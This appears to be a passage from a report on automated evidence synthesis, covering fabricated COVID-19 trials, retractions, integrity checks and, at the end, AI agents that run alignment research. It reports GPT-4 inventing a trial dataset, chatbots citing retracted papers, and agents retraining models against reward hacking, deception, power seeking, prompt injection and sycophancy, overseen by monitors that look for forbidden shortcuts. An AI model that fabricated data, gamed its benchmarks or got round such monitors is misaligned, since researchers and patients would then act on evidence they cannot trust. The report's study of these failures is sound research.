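| Elgazzar's trial | 0.08 | −2.53 | 0.73 | 1.9 | 13% |
| Low-risk trials | 0.96 | −0.04 | 0.28 | 13.0 | 87% |

The pooled log ratio is (1.9 × −2.53 + 13.0 × −0.04) / 14.9, or about −0.35, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.70. Including one trial with only an eighth of the weight changes the estimated reduction in deaths from 4% to 30%.

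A false result can distort the pooled estimate more under a random-effects model, which reviewers often choose when trials disagree. This model adds the same amount, τ², to every study's variance, so the weights become more equal. If τ² is 0.5, Elgazzar's trial gets 36% of the weight and the pooled ratio falls to 0.39. τ² grows as the trials disagree more, so a false result far from all the others increases its own influence.

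### The dispute over summary data

In September 2021, Lawrence, Kyle Sheldrick and colleagues published a letter in *Nature Medicine* arguing that meta-analyses based on summary data alone are inherently unreliable. Summary data are the totals and averages in a paper, such as the number of deaths in each group. A reviewer who sees only these cannot tell when several of the deaths are duplicate records. They therefore wanted reviewers to request the individual records from every trial and exclude any trial that did not share them, according to Medical Xpress' *Flaws in ivermectin data suggest COVID-19 meta-analyses need rethinking* (2021). They thought researchers could protect patients' privacy by anonymising the records and planning for this early.

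Meyerowitz-Katz told ScienceAlert that the only way to detect this kind of fraud is to check the individual records. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (Mo, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports supporting evidence from an audit at the journal *Anaesthesia*, whose editors examined patient-level data from 153 submitted trials and found false data in 44%.

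Even the summary data in Elgazzar's preprint looked wrong. For severely ill patients who did not take ivermectin, the preprint reported hospital stays of 9 to 25 days, with a mean of 18 and a standard deviation of 8. With that range and mean, the largest possible standard deviation is about √((25 − 18) × (18 − 9)), or 7.9 days, and it occurs only if every patient stays exactly 9 or 25 days. Rounding allows for some other values, as a reader pointed out to Brown, but real hospital stays aren't concentrated at two extremes like this. Sheldrick found other standard deviations in the preprint that were mathematically impossible.

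*Meta-analyses based on summary data can provide timely, thorough and reliable evidence* (2022), a reply published in *Nature Medicine* that March, has a title that ends with "don't dismiss them yet". There are good practical reasons for this position. Trial authors are slow to respond even to simple requests. Weibel, Meybohm and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of a Research Integrity Assessment (RIA) of Randomized Controlled Trials*, sent 165 queries to COVID-19 trial authors and received 35 answers. Excluding every trial without shared records would also discard many genuine ones. Ordinary quality assessment offers some protection too. Cruciani's team, for example, pooled Elgazzar's trial but rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low.

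Reviewers could compromise by requesting patient records only for the trials that most affect the result. They can find those trials by leaving out one at a time and recalculating the result. Hill was already in touch with the largest trial's researchers, and their data file was enough to expose the problem.

The case also shows the limits of accurate data extraction. A program that read Elgazzar's preprint without error would still have copied the false numbers, and a link from its summary to the preprint would have led to the sentence they came from.

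### Surgisphere

Excluding preprints would have kept out Elgazzar's trial, but not the studies behind the pandemic's other major scandal. In May 2020, two leading medical journals published studies based on data from Surgisphere, a US company that said it gathered patient records from hospitals around the world. According to *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* (O'Mathúna, 2022), the study in *The Lancet* covered almost 100,000 patients and reported more deaths among those taking hydroxychloroquine. The next day, the World Health Organization halted the drug's use in a large international trial, and other trials stopped too.

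Readers noticed that the data included more Australian COVID-19 patients than Australia had diagnosed at the time. Journalists asked Australian hospitals about Surgisphere, and none had heard of it. The company refused to let independent experts check the records, citing confidentiality. In June, all the authors except the company's owner retracted both papers and admitted that they had never seen the data. The hydroxychloroquine trials later restarted and helped show that the drug does not work against COVID-19.

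An April 2020 preprint on ivermectin also used Surgisphere's data. Its second version reported death rates of 1.4% with the drug and 8.5% without it. Carlos Chaccour, a physician who had worked in Africa, noticed that it included three African patients on ventilators at a time when doctors had identified only two COVID-19 patients in Africa, neither of them on a ventilator. Software could make such comparisons with public case counts, but someone has to think of the right one, as Chaccour did because he knew African hospitals.

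### How retracted studies stay in use

During the pandemic, many readers could not tell that a paper had been retracted. *Inconsistent and incomplete retraction of published research* (Frampton, Woods and Scott, 2021) examined 46 COVID-19 papers retracted by 19 December 2020. Fifteen of the retractions (33%) came without a reason. For 27 of the papers (59%), a copy of the full text or abstract was still online with nothing to show it had been retracted. One paper claiming a link between 5G and COVID-19 was available in full on at least 60 websites.

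The World Health Organization (WHO) literature collection included the abstract of at least one of the retracted papers without marking it as retracted. CORD-19 took records from the WHO's COVID-19 database, so a text-mining tool could have received a retracted paper with no notice of the retraction.

The missing reasons matter because a retraction does not always mean the data are false. Authors had withdrawn eight of the 46 papers, mostly preprints, to update them, and four journals had accidentally published the same paper twice. A program that deletes every retracted record will lose some sound studies, and without a stated reason it can't separate them from the unsound ones.

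*Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Furuse, 2024) found that COVID-19 papers were retracted at a lower rate than papers on influenza, tuberculosis or hepatitis C. It counted 40 retracted COVID-19 papers from 2020 to 2022 in PubMed. But PubMed does not index many preprints, and more papers may have been retracted since the count in 2023.

Outside the pandemic, retractions usually take years. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* (Bakker, Boughton and colleagues, 2023) cites an average of nearly 33 months from publication to retraction, and evidence that more than 94% of later citations in biomedicine do not mention the retraction. In another study, researchers told review teams that their systematic reviews had cited retracted trials, and 89% of the reviews were still uncorrected a year later. Cruciani's team submitted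 their meta-analysis in August 2021 without knowing that Research Square had withdrawn Elgazzar's preprint the month before.

The largest study of the consequences is VITALITY, which Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*. They identified 1,330 retracted trials and searched for reviews that had pooled them. They found 4,095 affected meta-analyses in 847 reviews, all traceable to just 312 of the trials. The researchers could reproduce 3,902 of the meta-analyses exactly, and recalculated each one without the retracted trials:

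| Change after removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% |
| Statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Both direction and significance | 3.9% |
| Size of the effect, by more than 50% | 15.7% |

In one review of drugs for nausea after surgery, removing the retracted trials cut a comparison from 19 trials to three, and the ratio fell from a significant 1.36 to a non-significant 0.94. Small meta-analyses were the most vulnerable. About 38% of the reviews were published after at least one of their trials had been retracted, so checking for retractions could have prevented the problem.

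These percentages probably overstate the damage done by false data. Removing any trial from a small meta-analysis can change the result, and Xu and colleagues did not remove sound trials for comparison. Removing trials retracted for reasons other than data problems changed the direction of the effect almost as often (8.0%) as removing trials with data problems (8.5%). The team also seems to have counted a change whenever removal left no trials, as it did in 205 of the 4,095 meta-analyses.

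VITALITY could include only trials that someone had already found to be unreliable. It traced 68 of the most seriously affected reviews to 157 clinical guidelines. Not every guideline relied on the affected result, but a bad trial can spread widely once a review has pooled it.

### Language models and retracted papers

Language models can spread retracted work further because their training data may include a paper but not its later retraction. Thelwall and colleagues tested this in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025). They asked GPT-4o mini to assess the quality of each of 217 retracted or otherwise questionable papers 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the papers received fairly high scores. The researchers then asked the model whether 61 claims from retracted papers were true, and it answered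 positively about two-thirds of the time.

GPT-4o mini was a small model and was not searching the web. Search tools can look up a paper's status, but four of them cited retracted papers without noting the retractions when *MIT Technology Review* tested them in 2025. In response to questions based on 21 retracted papers, Elicit cited five of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18. Ai2 ScholarQA comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which had maintained CORD-19. Consensus then added better retraction data, and in a repeat test two months later it cited only five.

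That improvement suggests much of the problem is easy to fix. Crossref, which registers most DOIs for papers, acquired the Retraction Watch database in 2023, and programs can now query it directly. Mo and colleagues put its size at over 55,000 retractions. A research assistant could check every paper against it before answering, and again before a user relies on a saved report.

A lookup can miss a retraction because no database is complete, and Bakker and colleagues report that a paper's status can differ from one database to another. A lookup also finds nothing until someone retracts the paper, which took a median of 21 months for the trials in VITALITY. An assistant that checked Elgazzar's preprint during the eight months before its withdrawal would have found no warning.

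### Machine-written papers

Elgazzar's file was easy to recognise as false because someone had made it by copying and pasting. Language models can now produce more varied text and data. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak and colleagues, 2025) estimates, from a sudden rise in the use of certain words, that authors used language models on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. Most of this may be harmless editing, especially by authors whose first language is not English, so the estimate is evidence that machine-written text is common but not that the research is false.

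A rise in formulaic papers is more worrying. Suchak and colleagues (2025) counted papers that link a single factor to a single disease using NHANES, a public US health survey. Journals published about four a year from 2014 to 2021, but 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. The researchers suspect that AI tools and paper mills (businesses that sell manuscripts or authorship) contributed to the increase, though they could not prove it for individual papers. The data in such papers are real, but someone who tests hundreds of pairs and publishes only the significant ones will produce many false findings. A review that pools these papers will be biased toward positive results, as will one that lacks disappointing trials.

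Paper mills have reached clinical trials too. Of the 1,330 retracted trials in VITALITY, 172 (13%) were marked as paper-mill products.

Models can also invent patient records, which weakens the remedy that Lawrence and colleagues proposed. In 2023 Taloni and colleagues had GPT-4 create a dataset for an eye-surgery trial that never happened, with results favouring one operation. Two specialists who examined it for *Nature* found that many patients' names did not match their sex and that suspiciously many ages ended in 7 or 8. A more careful forger, or a newer model, could avoid both mistakes. Mo and colleagues warn that invented records can be statistically plausible, and that existing tests will not catch them if the forger also calculates the statistics correctly.

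### Automated integrity checks

The simplest checks are arithmetic. The GRIM test checks whether a reported average is possible. If 20 patients each spend a whole number of days in hospital, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so 5.27 days cannot be right. Statcheck recalculates p-values from the other statistics in a paper. The Carlisle method tests whether the groups in a trial were as similar at the start as random allocation would make them. On a strict setting, it flagged about 1.6% of the unretracted trials in a set of 5,087, but nobody knows how many of the flagged trials were unsound.

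Language models can check for a wider range of errors, but they also raise false alarms. YesNoError, a project launched in late 2024, used them to scan tens of thousands of papers. Brown, who had analysed Elgazzar's file, checked 40 papers the project had flagged and found 14 false positives, according to *Nature*'s *AI tools are spotting errors in research papers* (2025). Some were figures marked as missing that were in the paper. This was a small check of an early system, and current models are much stronger.

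Even a good detector produces many false alarms when fabrication is rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 trials are fabricated, and that a program flags 90% of these and 10% of the sound ones. It flags 45 fabricated trials and 95 sound ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged trials are sound. The program would still be useful for choosing which trials a person should examine, but automatically excluding all 140 would discard good evidence and be unfair to many researchers. Mo and colleagues also recommend that people make the final decision and that developers publish error rates.

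Human checks also have problems. Weibel and colleagues applied a six-part checklist to 206 COVID-19 trials from 23 reviews. The checklist covers retraction, advance registration, ethics approval, authorship, and whether the methods and results are plausible. The team excluded 59 trials (29%), put 79 (38%) on hold, found that 11 were not randomised, and had no concerns about the remaining 57 (28%). Two assessors working separately agreed only moderately (kappa 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and a senior colleague had to reassess much of their work.

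The most common reason for exclusion was late or missing registration. This rule would have excluded Elgazzar's trial without anyone opening the data file, because Elgazzar and colleagues registered it only after posting the first version of their paper. But late registration is common and does not prove that data are false. Weibel and colleagues had no independent way to tell which of the 59 trials were unsound, so they could not estimate the checklist's error rate. Keeping only the trials that passed cut the typical meta-analysis by 60%. The direction of the effect rarely changed, but the results became much less certain.

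Reviewers excluded over 40% of the candidate trials from their first Cochrane review of ivermectin to use the checklist, and this did change the conclusions. The benefit of strict checking therefore seems to depend on the subject, and is greatest when a few bad trials supply most of the apparent effect.

*INSPECT-SR* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer tool with 21 checks. In user tests, assessing a trial took a median of 45 minutes, and the developers recommend that two people assess each trial independently. At that rate, checking 206 trials would take about 310 person-hours. Software could do some of the work immediately, such as looking up retractions, testing averages, and comparing a trial's registration date with the date it enrolled its first patient. Comparing those dates would have flagged Elgazzar's trial while Hill was still preparing his meta-analysis.

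## Who used the tools and what they changed

Most of the tests described so far measured how accurately a program searched, screened or summarised. A program can do well on such a test without anyone using it. People can use it without finishing sooner, and a faster review does not necessarily lead to a better decision. Researchers have measured use fairly well and time saved less well, and most of their evaluations did not cover decisions.

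### How many reviews used machine learning

Published reviews are the best record of use, because authors are supposed to describe their methods. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* (Scotti, Young and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,271 reviews published from 2017 to 2024. Most came from Cochrane, and the rest from the Campbell Collaboration, which reviews social policy, and the journal *Environmental Evidence*. Only 121 (5%) reported using machine learning. Of these, 115 used it for screening, five for searching, one for data extraction and one for analysis.

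| Year | Reviews | Reported using machine learning | Used software with optional machine learning, without saying whether it was on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 314 | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| 2020 | 292 | 3.1% | 4.5% |
| 2021 | 299 | 8.4% | 6.0% |
| 2022 | 215 | 8.4% | 26.5% |
| 2023 | 264 | 13.3% | 34.8% |
| 2024 | 214 | 12.1% | 36.9% |

The last column jumped in 2022 mostly because Covidence, the most popular screening program, added machine learning that year. Many of its users may never have noticed or may have finished screening before the update. The true share for 2024 could be anywhere from 12% to 49%.

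Reported use nearly tripled between 2020 and 2021, but the pandemic may not be the reason. About two-thirds of the 121 reviews used Cochrane's classifier for randomised trials, alone or with volunteer screeners. Cochrane introduced the classifier in late 2018, and a review started then could easily have taken until 2021 to appear.

About 77% of the teams that used machine learning for screening gave no reason for using it, and 23 reviews mentioned saving work. Four teams had planned to use Cochrane's system but found too few records to make it worthwhile. Another stopped using a ranking feature that did not work as they expected. The one team that tried RobotReviewer for data extraction found that it had misclassified two studies as randomised trials, and assessed the risk of bias by hand.

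Many reviews also left out information that readers would need to judge the result. In 96 reviews, software discarded some records that nobody had read, and nobody can tell how many eligible studies those reviews lost. Of the 96, 57 did not say how the team had chosen the cutoff. Nine used a fixed probability, ranging from under 0.1% to under 70%, without justifying it.

These publishers have stricter methods than most, so the figures may not apply to the thousands of COVID-19 reviews that appeared elsewhere. Researchers in general have since taken up AI quickly. Issues in Science and Technology's *Charting a Course for AI in Science* cites a survey in which 58% of respondents said they used AI tools in their work in 2025, up from 37% in 2024, though only 27% thought they had enough training.

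### Who used the systems of 2020

The Cochrane register, the UK living map and COVID-NMA were the clearest cases of routine use during the pandemic. All three had developers on or close to the team, so the software fitted work people were already doing.

It is harder to tell who used the public search engines. The download count for CORD-19 is a poor guide because it includes repeat downloads by developers who fetched every new release and leaves out doctors who used websites built on the corpus. TREC-COVID did not study users.

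BioCreative, a long-running series of text-mining evaluations, recruited more than 30 volunteers to try seven COVID-19 systems in 2021. Six to eight people tested each system. They followed a guided exercise, explored the system with their own examples and then filled in a standard usability questionnaire. Most volunteers liked the systems, especially those that were easy to learn and let them filter or download the results.

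The exercise measured volunteers' satisfaction, not whether they found correct answers or found them faster. Different people tested each system, so the scores can't be used to rank the systems. Only about half of the volunteers worked on COVID-19, and the developers complained that too few were laboratory scientists or clinicians, the people they had built the systems for. The exercise also took place more than a year after the first release of CORD-19, when many people had already formed habits.

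### Barriers in public health bodies

Public health organisations needed faster reviews but seldom used automated tools. *Overcoming the challenges of using automated technologies for public health evidence synthesis* (Hocking, Parkinson and colleagues, 2023), a study funded by the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, used focus groups to examine why. Participants did not trust results when they could not see how a tool had reached them. They also lacked the time and skills to learn new software, and some worried about losing their jobs. Most tools handled only one step of a review and did not work with the tools for the next, and many required a paid licence. Another obstacle was that journals did not say whether they would accept reviews produced with automated tools.

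An emergency is also a bad time to change how people work, because the staff who must learn a new tool have the least time. One European public health authority did introduce automation for its COVID-19 reviews. An expert member of staff tried each tool first and then helped colleagues, while managers explained why the reviewers' own skills were still necessary. This is a single example from a focus group, but it suggests that an organisation should choose and test its tools before it urgently needs them.

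### The rules since 2025

Reviewers now have clearer guidance in RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), a set of recommendations for reviewers, tool developers, publishers and others. More than 30 authors contributed, and the work began with a survey that drew 164 responses, according to a presentation hosted by the US National Academies.

In October 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI (an Australian health evidence organisation) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence jointly endorsed the aims of RAISE. Their *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) allows review authors to use AI if they can show that it will not undermine the review. A person must oversee the AI, and the authors remain responsible for any mistakes.

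Authors must report any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study is eligible or how strong the evidence is, but generally not AI that only corrects spelling. They must name the tool, its version and the date they used it, and cite evidence that it works for a review like theirs. They should also declare any financial interest in it. Developers should publish their tests and their tools' known weaknesses.

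The position does not set a minimum recall. Authors have to consider who will use the review, how much error those people can tolerate and how to limit it. This is sensible, because missing studies matters less in a quick overview than in a treatment guideline, but two teams could accept very different levels of recall and both comply. Cochrane's rapid review specialists published a separate statement a month later, *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews* (Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues, 2025).

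Better reporting will probably depend on editors. PRISMA, the most widely used reporting standard for systematic reviews, has recommended since its 2020 update that authors describe any screening classifier and how they validated it. Many of the reviews that Scotti and colleagues examined were published after that update and still omitted these details.

### How much time the tools saved

Only one of the 222 studies that Harasgama and colleagues reviewed was a randomised trial. The nine that looked at time or workload used a measure called work saved over sampling:

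work saved = share of records discarded − (1 − recall)

The Cochrane COVID-19 classifier discarded 24.1% of records with 98.9% recall, so its score for work saved is 24.1% − 1.1%, or 23.0%. The score subtracts 1.1% because skipping that share of records at random would lose about the same share of eligible studies. It counts records, not hours, and leaves out the time people spend setting up the software and checking its decisions.

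Screening also takes up less of a review than its tedium suggests. Scotti and colleagues estimate that the average review in 2024 had 9,377 records to screen, which would take one person 78 hours at 30 seconds each. Two reviewers who each screened the whole list for 35 hours a week would need a little over two weeks. Screening ten times faster would save two weeks of a 67-week review, or 3%. The real saving may be larger, because few reviewers screen full-time and the work often takes months.

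Tóth, Berek and colleagues (2024), in *Automation of systematic reviews of biomedical literature*, examined 123 articles published up to late 2022 and similarly concluded that most tools automated one step and saved only a modest amount of time on the whole review. Only 15 of the articles were reviews that had used automation to answer some other question, while the other 108 were about the automation methods themselves.

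Meanwhile, the average number of records per review kept growing. It was 3,514 in 2017, and a classifier that removed 24% of the 2024 total would still leave reviewers with about twice that many. Systems such as otto-SR, which automate most of the steps, could save far more work, but the published savings come mainly from older tools that each did one job.

### What settled the main treatment questions

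None of the evaluations described so far compared decisions made with a tool to decisions made without one. The decision to use baricitinib is the best candidate for one that software influenced, but regulators acted only after a trial. For the two most disputed drugs of early 2020, dexamethasone and hydroxychloroquine, the most important evidence came from the RECOVERY trial.

RECOVERY tested several existing drugs at once in 176 British hospital organisations. Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021), in *Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19*, and Horby, Mafham and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Hydroxychloroquine in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19*, describe how it worked:

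1. A doctor entered a few facts about a consenting patient on a website and ruled out any drug that the hospital lacked or that was clearly wrong for that patient.
2. The website randomly assigned the patient to usual care alone or to usual care plus one of the remaining drugs. Usual care got twice as many patients as any single drug.
3. Staff filled in one online form when the patient died or went home, or after 28 days. National health records supplied most of the rest.
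4. An independent committee looked at the results about every two weeks, and would alert the investigators once the evidence on deaths was strong enough to change treatment.

The trial did not require laboratory measurements or scans. Because it added so little work, about 10% of all COVID-19 patients in British hospitals took part.

| Drug and patients | Died within 28 days, drug | Died within 28 days, usual care | Ratio of death rates (95% confidence interval) |
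|---|---|---|---|
| Dexamethasone, all patients | 22.9% | 25.7% | 0.83 (0.75–0.93) |
| Dexamethasone, on a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% | 0.64 (0.51–0.81) |
| Dexamethasone, on oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% | 0.82 (0.72–0.94) |
| Dexamethasone, no oxygen | 17.8% | 14.0% | 1.19 (0.92–1.55) |
| Hydroxychloroquine, all patients | 27.0% | 25.0% | 1.09 (0.97–1.23) |

Dexamethasone saved lives among patients who needed oxygen, and may have harmed those who did not. The RECOVERY trial's investigators announced this on 16 June 2020, less than 100 days after first drafting the protocol, and British hospitals adopted the drug the same day. The investigators had stopped giving patients hydroxychloroquine on 5 June, when the data showed no benefit. Patients and doctors knew who was getting which drug, which could have biased reports of symptoms but is much less likely to have affected the death count.

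A better search could not have found the dexamethasone result earlier, because the evidence did not exist. Many guidelines advised against steroids, while Chinese guidelines recommended them for severe cases, and in some hospitals half of the patients received them. Earlier studies of steroids for SARS, MERS and influenza were mostly small, and they varied in dose and in how ill the patients were. Hydroxychloroquine also lacked reliable evidence, despite many papers. Some observational studies found a benefit and others did not, and several small trials were inconclusive. Martin Landray, who helped lead RECOVERY, complained of "an absence of reliable information from large randomised trials", as Cambridge Network reported. He had an interest in saying so, but TREC-COVID's assessors had labelled 543 papers on hydroxychloroquine as fully relevant, and those that came before RECOVERY had not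 settled whether the drug worked.

### Small trials and repeated reviews

Small trials could not settle these questions. RECOVERY's steering committee calculated that it needed 2,000 patients on dexamethasone and 4,000 on usual care to have a 90% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 20% to 16%. If a trial had only 100 patients in each group and the same death rates as RECOVERY, the difference would be 2.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The margin in RECOVERY was 2.2 points.

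A meta-analysis of 30 such trials could in principle have been about as precise as RECOVERY, but only if the trials had used similar doses, enrolled similar patients, and all reported deaths. They would also have had to report results separately by severity, since dexamethasone's effect depended on whether a patient needed oxygen.

Repeating a review adds no new patient data. *Dexamethasone in the Treatment of COVID-19* cites four favourable reviews and meta-analyses of steroids. One of them pooled five studies and reached the same conclusion as RECOVERY about which patients benefit. Some repetition is useful because a second team may catch a mistake. However, several meta-analyses of ivermectin pooled the same fabricated trial, and their agreement made the drug look better supported than it was.

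Researchers started thousands of COVID-19 drug trials and found few effective treatments for hospital patients, according to *Dexamethasone for Inpatients With COVID-19 in a National Cohort*. The same paper says the US recommendation to give steroids rested largely on the RECOVERY trial. Some smaller steroid trials also found a benefit, but their estimates of its size varied.

### Would faster reading have helped?

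For treatments, the main limit seems to have been a lack of good studies rather than reading speed. The RECOVERY trial's dates allow a rough calculation. Suppose researchers first spend two weeks finding and reading the existing studies, and software makes this ten times faster.

| Step | Days | Days with faster reading |
|---|---|---|
| Find and read existing studies | 14 | 1.4 |
| Draft the protocol and prepare | 10 | 10 |
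| Recruit patients (19 March to 8 June) | 81 | 81 |
| Analyse and announce (to 16 June) | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 113 | 100.4 |

The whole process becomes 11% shorter. Even instant reading could save at most 14 days. RECOVERY was exceptionally quick, and if recruitment had taken a year, the saving would have been about 3%. If 20% of patients had joined instead of 10%, the trial would have saved about 40 days, roughly three times as much as the faster search.

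Still, twelve or thirteen days can save many lives in a pandemic. Dexamethasone prevented about one death for every eight patients on a ventilator. If 100 patients a day were going onto ventilators, having the result 12.6 days earlier would have prevented about 155 deaths.

Faster reading could also help researchers choose which drugs to test. RECOVERY gave hydroxychloroquine to 1,561 patients who could have received another candidate drug. If a country can test ten drugs and 5% of the plausible candidates work, it will find 0.5 effective drugs on average, with about a 40% chance of finding at least one. If better use of the literature raised the share of tested drugs that work to 10%, the average would double, as it would with twice as many trials. Baricitinib is a single example of this approach succeeding.

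Text mining also contributed to laboratory science. The scientists who built the COVID-19 Disease Map, a detailed diagram of how the virus affects human cells, used molecular interactions that software had extracted from CORD-19. *COVID19 Disease Map, a computational knowledge repository of virus–host interaction mechanisms* explains that each interaction came with a reference to its source article and sentence, so a curator could check it. But a more complete map is still several steps away from a treatment.

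The argument about trials does not apply to every question. Governments needed to know when infected people became contagious, and observational studies could answer that within weeks. Once such studies exist, most of the remaining delay is the time needed to find, check and combine them. A review that took two weeks instead of a year, like the one on people without symptoms, could still inform quarantine rules while they mattered.

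Automation can also make a review more complete rather than faster. Tóth and colleagues found that some automated reviews used software alongside full human screening to catch extra studies, and searches for the UK living map found more eligible records after a change of database. Flemyng and colleagues suggest using AI as a second screener in rapid reviews, where a single person often screens the abstracts and misses an estimated 13% of relevant studies. If the software missed 5%, independently of the person, the two together would miss only 0.65%. In practice, both tend to miss studies with vague abstracts, so the true figure would be higher.

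Much stronger AI has not removed the limit on testing. In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the US and Britain, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers, from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, concluded that the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) also says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate AI-generated ideas.

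The survey relies on scientists' own estimates. A growing backlog of hypotheses can be useful if the new ones are better than the old, because scientists can test the most promising first and get more from the same number of experiments. But someone has to spend part of those seven hours sorting through the new hypotheses if they are only more numerous.

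## Automated synthesis in alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Some alignment researchers now use AI agents to read the literature, propose methods and test them. Like doctors in 2020, these researchers have little time and must decide how much to trust conclusions that software helped produce.

### A young literature in a hurry

The time pressure comes from the pace of AI development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the forecasters of the AI Futures Project say that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. If such AI speeds up the development of stronger systems while people do safety research at their old pace, that research may come too late. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, gives this as the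 main reason for having AI do much of the safety research as well.

Reviewers of alignment research have less information than reviewers of drug trials. Much of the research appears in preprints, company reports and forum posts that no journal has reviewed. Researchers seldom repeat one another's experiments. The field also has no equivalent of the trial registers that let medical reviewers find studies that were started but never published.

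The results are also hard to combine. A meta-analysis of drug trials can pool deaths because every trial counts them the same way, but a score on an honesty test and a measurement of a model's internal workings have no common unit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says the science of losing control of AI is still in its infancy. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control, and companies rarely make standardised claims that outsiders could test.

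AI is also increasing the number of papers in some fields. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of the two editions before 2027, according to the programme committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026). In November 2026, the public list for the 2027 edition showed 1,665 submissions, even though the committee had limited each author to five. The committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, and it now requires a video of an author explaining the work.

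AI may not account for the whole increase, since the rules changed in the same year. But here the tools that help researchers read papers also help them write more, whereas the surge of 2020 came from people studying a new disease. Theoretical computer scientists can at least check a proof line by line, but most alignment papers report experiments, and readers have to judge what the results mean.

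### Nine agents and a shared survey

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, described a system that covers most of the research process. They built it in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They chose ten known alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each one, AI agents had to find a way of retraining a small, freely available model so that it misbehaved less. The system works as follows:

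1. Four agents search the web and write a shared survey of earlier methods. They divide the work into general safety training, methods for the particular failure, its causes and measurement, and recent related research. Each entry explains a method's main idea, says when it should help and gives a recipe for repeating it.
2. Five other agents, the automated researchers, read the survey, a description of the task and the results so far. Each one searches the web again, ranks a few candidate methods and chooses one.
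3. The agent writes a short paper about its method, with at least five references, before it has any results. The system then locks the paper.
4. Two AI monitors read the code. One looks for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark questions, and the other checks that the code does what the paper describes.
5. The agent trains the small model for about half an hour on one graphics processor.
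6. A separate program scores the model on three to five benchmarks and posts the result where all five agents can see it.

Each agent then repeats the process from step 2 for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop improving. Agents can add to the survey as they work.

The survey is closer to an informal literature review than to a systematic one. Its purpose is to find promising methods rather than every study of each method, so it can tolerate lower recall than a review meant to estimate a drug's effect. Locking the paper in advance serves part of the purpose of a trial register, because it prevents an agent from changing its stated reasoning to fit the result.

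The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the new model achieves:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.5 to 0.8 closes 60% of the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean across benchmarks, which favors methods that improve all of them. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and 7.5% on a third, its overall score is 30%, while the ordinary average would be 42.5%. A method that fails to improve one of the benchmarks scores zero overall.

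### What the automated researchers achieved

The agents found a method that improved the model on every failure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report the following scores for the best ones:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Contradicts, under pressure, what it says in neutral conditions | 82% |
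| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or tool output | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
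| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Agrees with a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The improvements also appeared in other tests. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on an extra benchmark the agents never saw. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In an automated audit called Petri, where another AI model generates new scenarios and rates the worst behaviour in each conversation, the retrained models did better on almost every failure.

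In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of a slightly more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on the audit. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The test covered only the ten failures, so it does not show that the two versions were similarly safe overall.

For comparison, the team collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the failures and had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea on all seven failures the ideas covered, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to pass the best human idea's score. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

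The comparison favours the agents in two ways, both of which Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge. The people submitted an idea and never saw how it scored, while the agents could adjust their methods after every result. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scores, so it probably includes some luck. If 150 methods all had a true score of 50, and scoring errors had a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score would still be about 63 on average.

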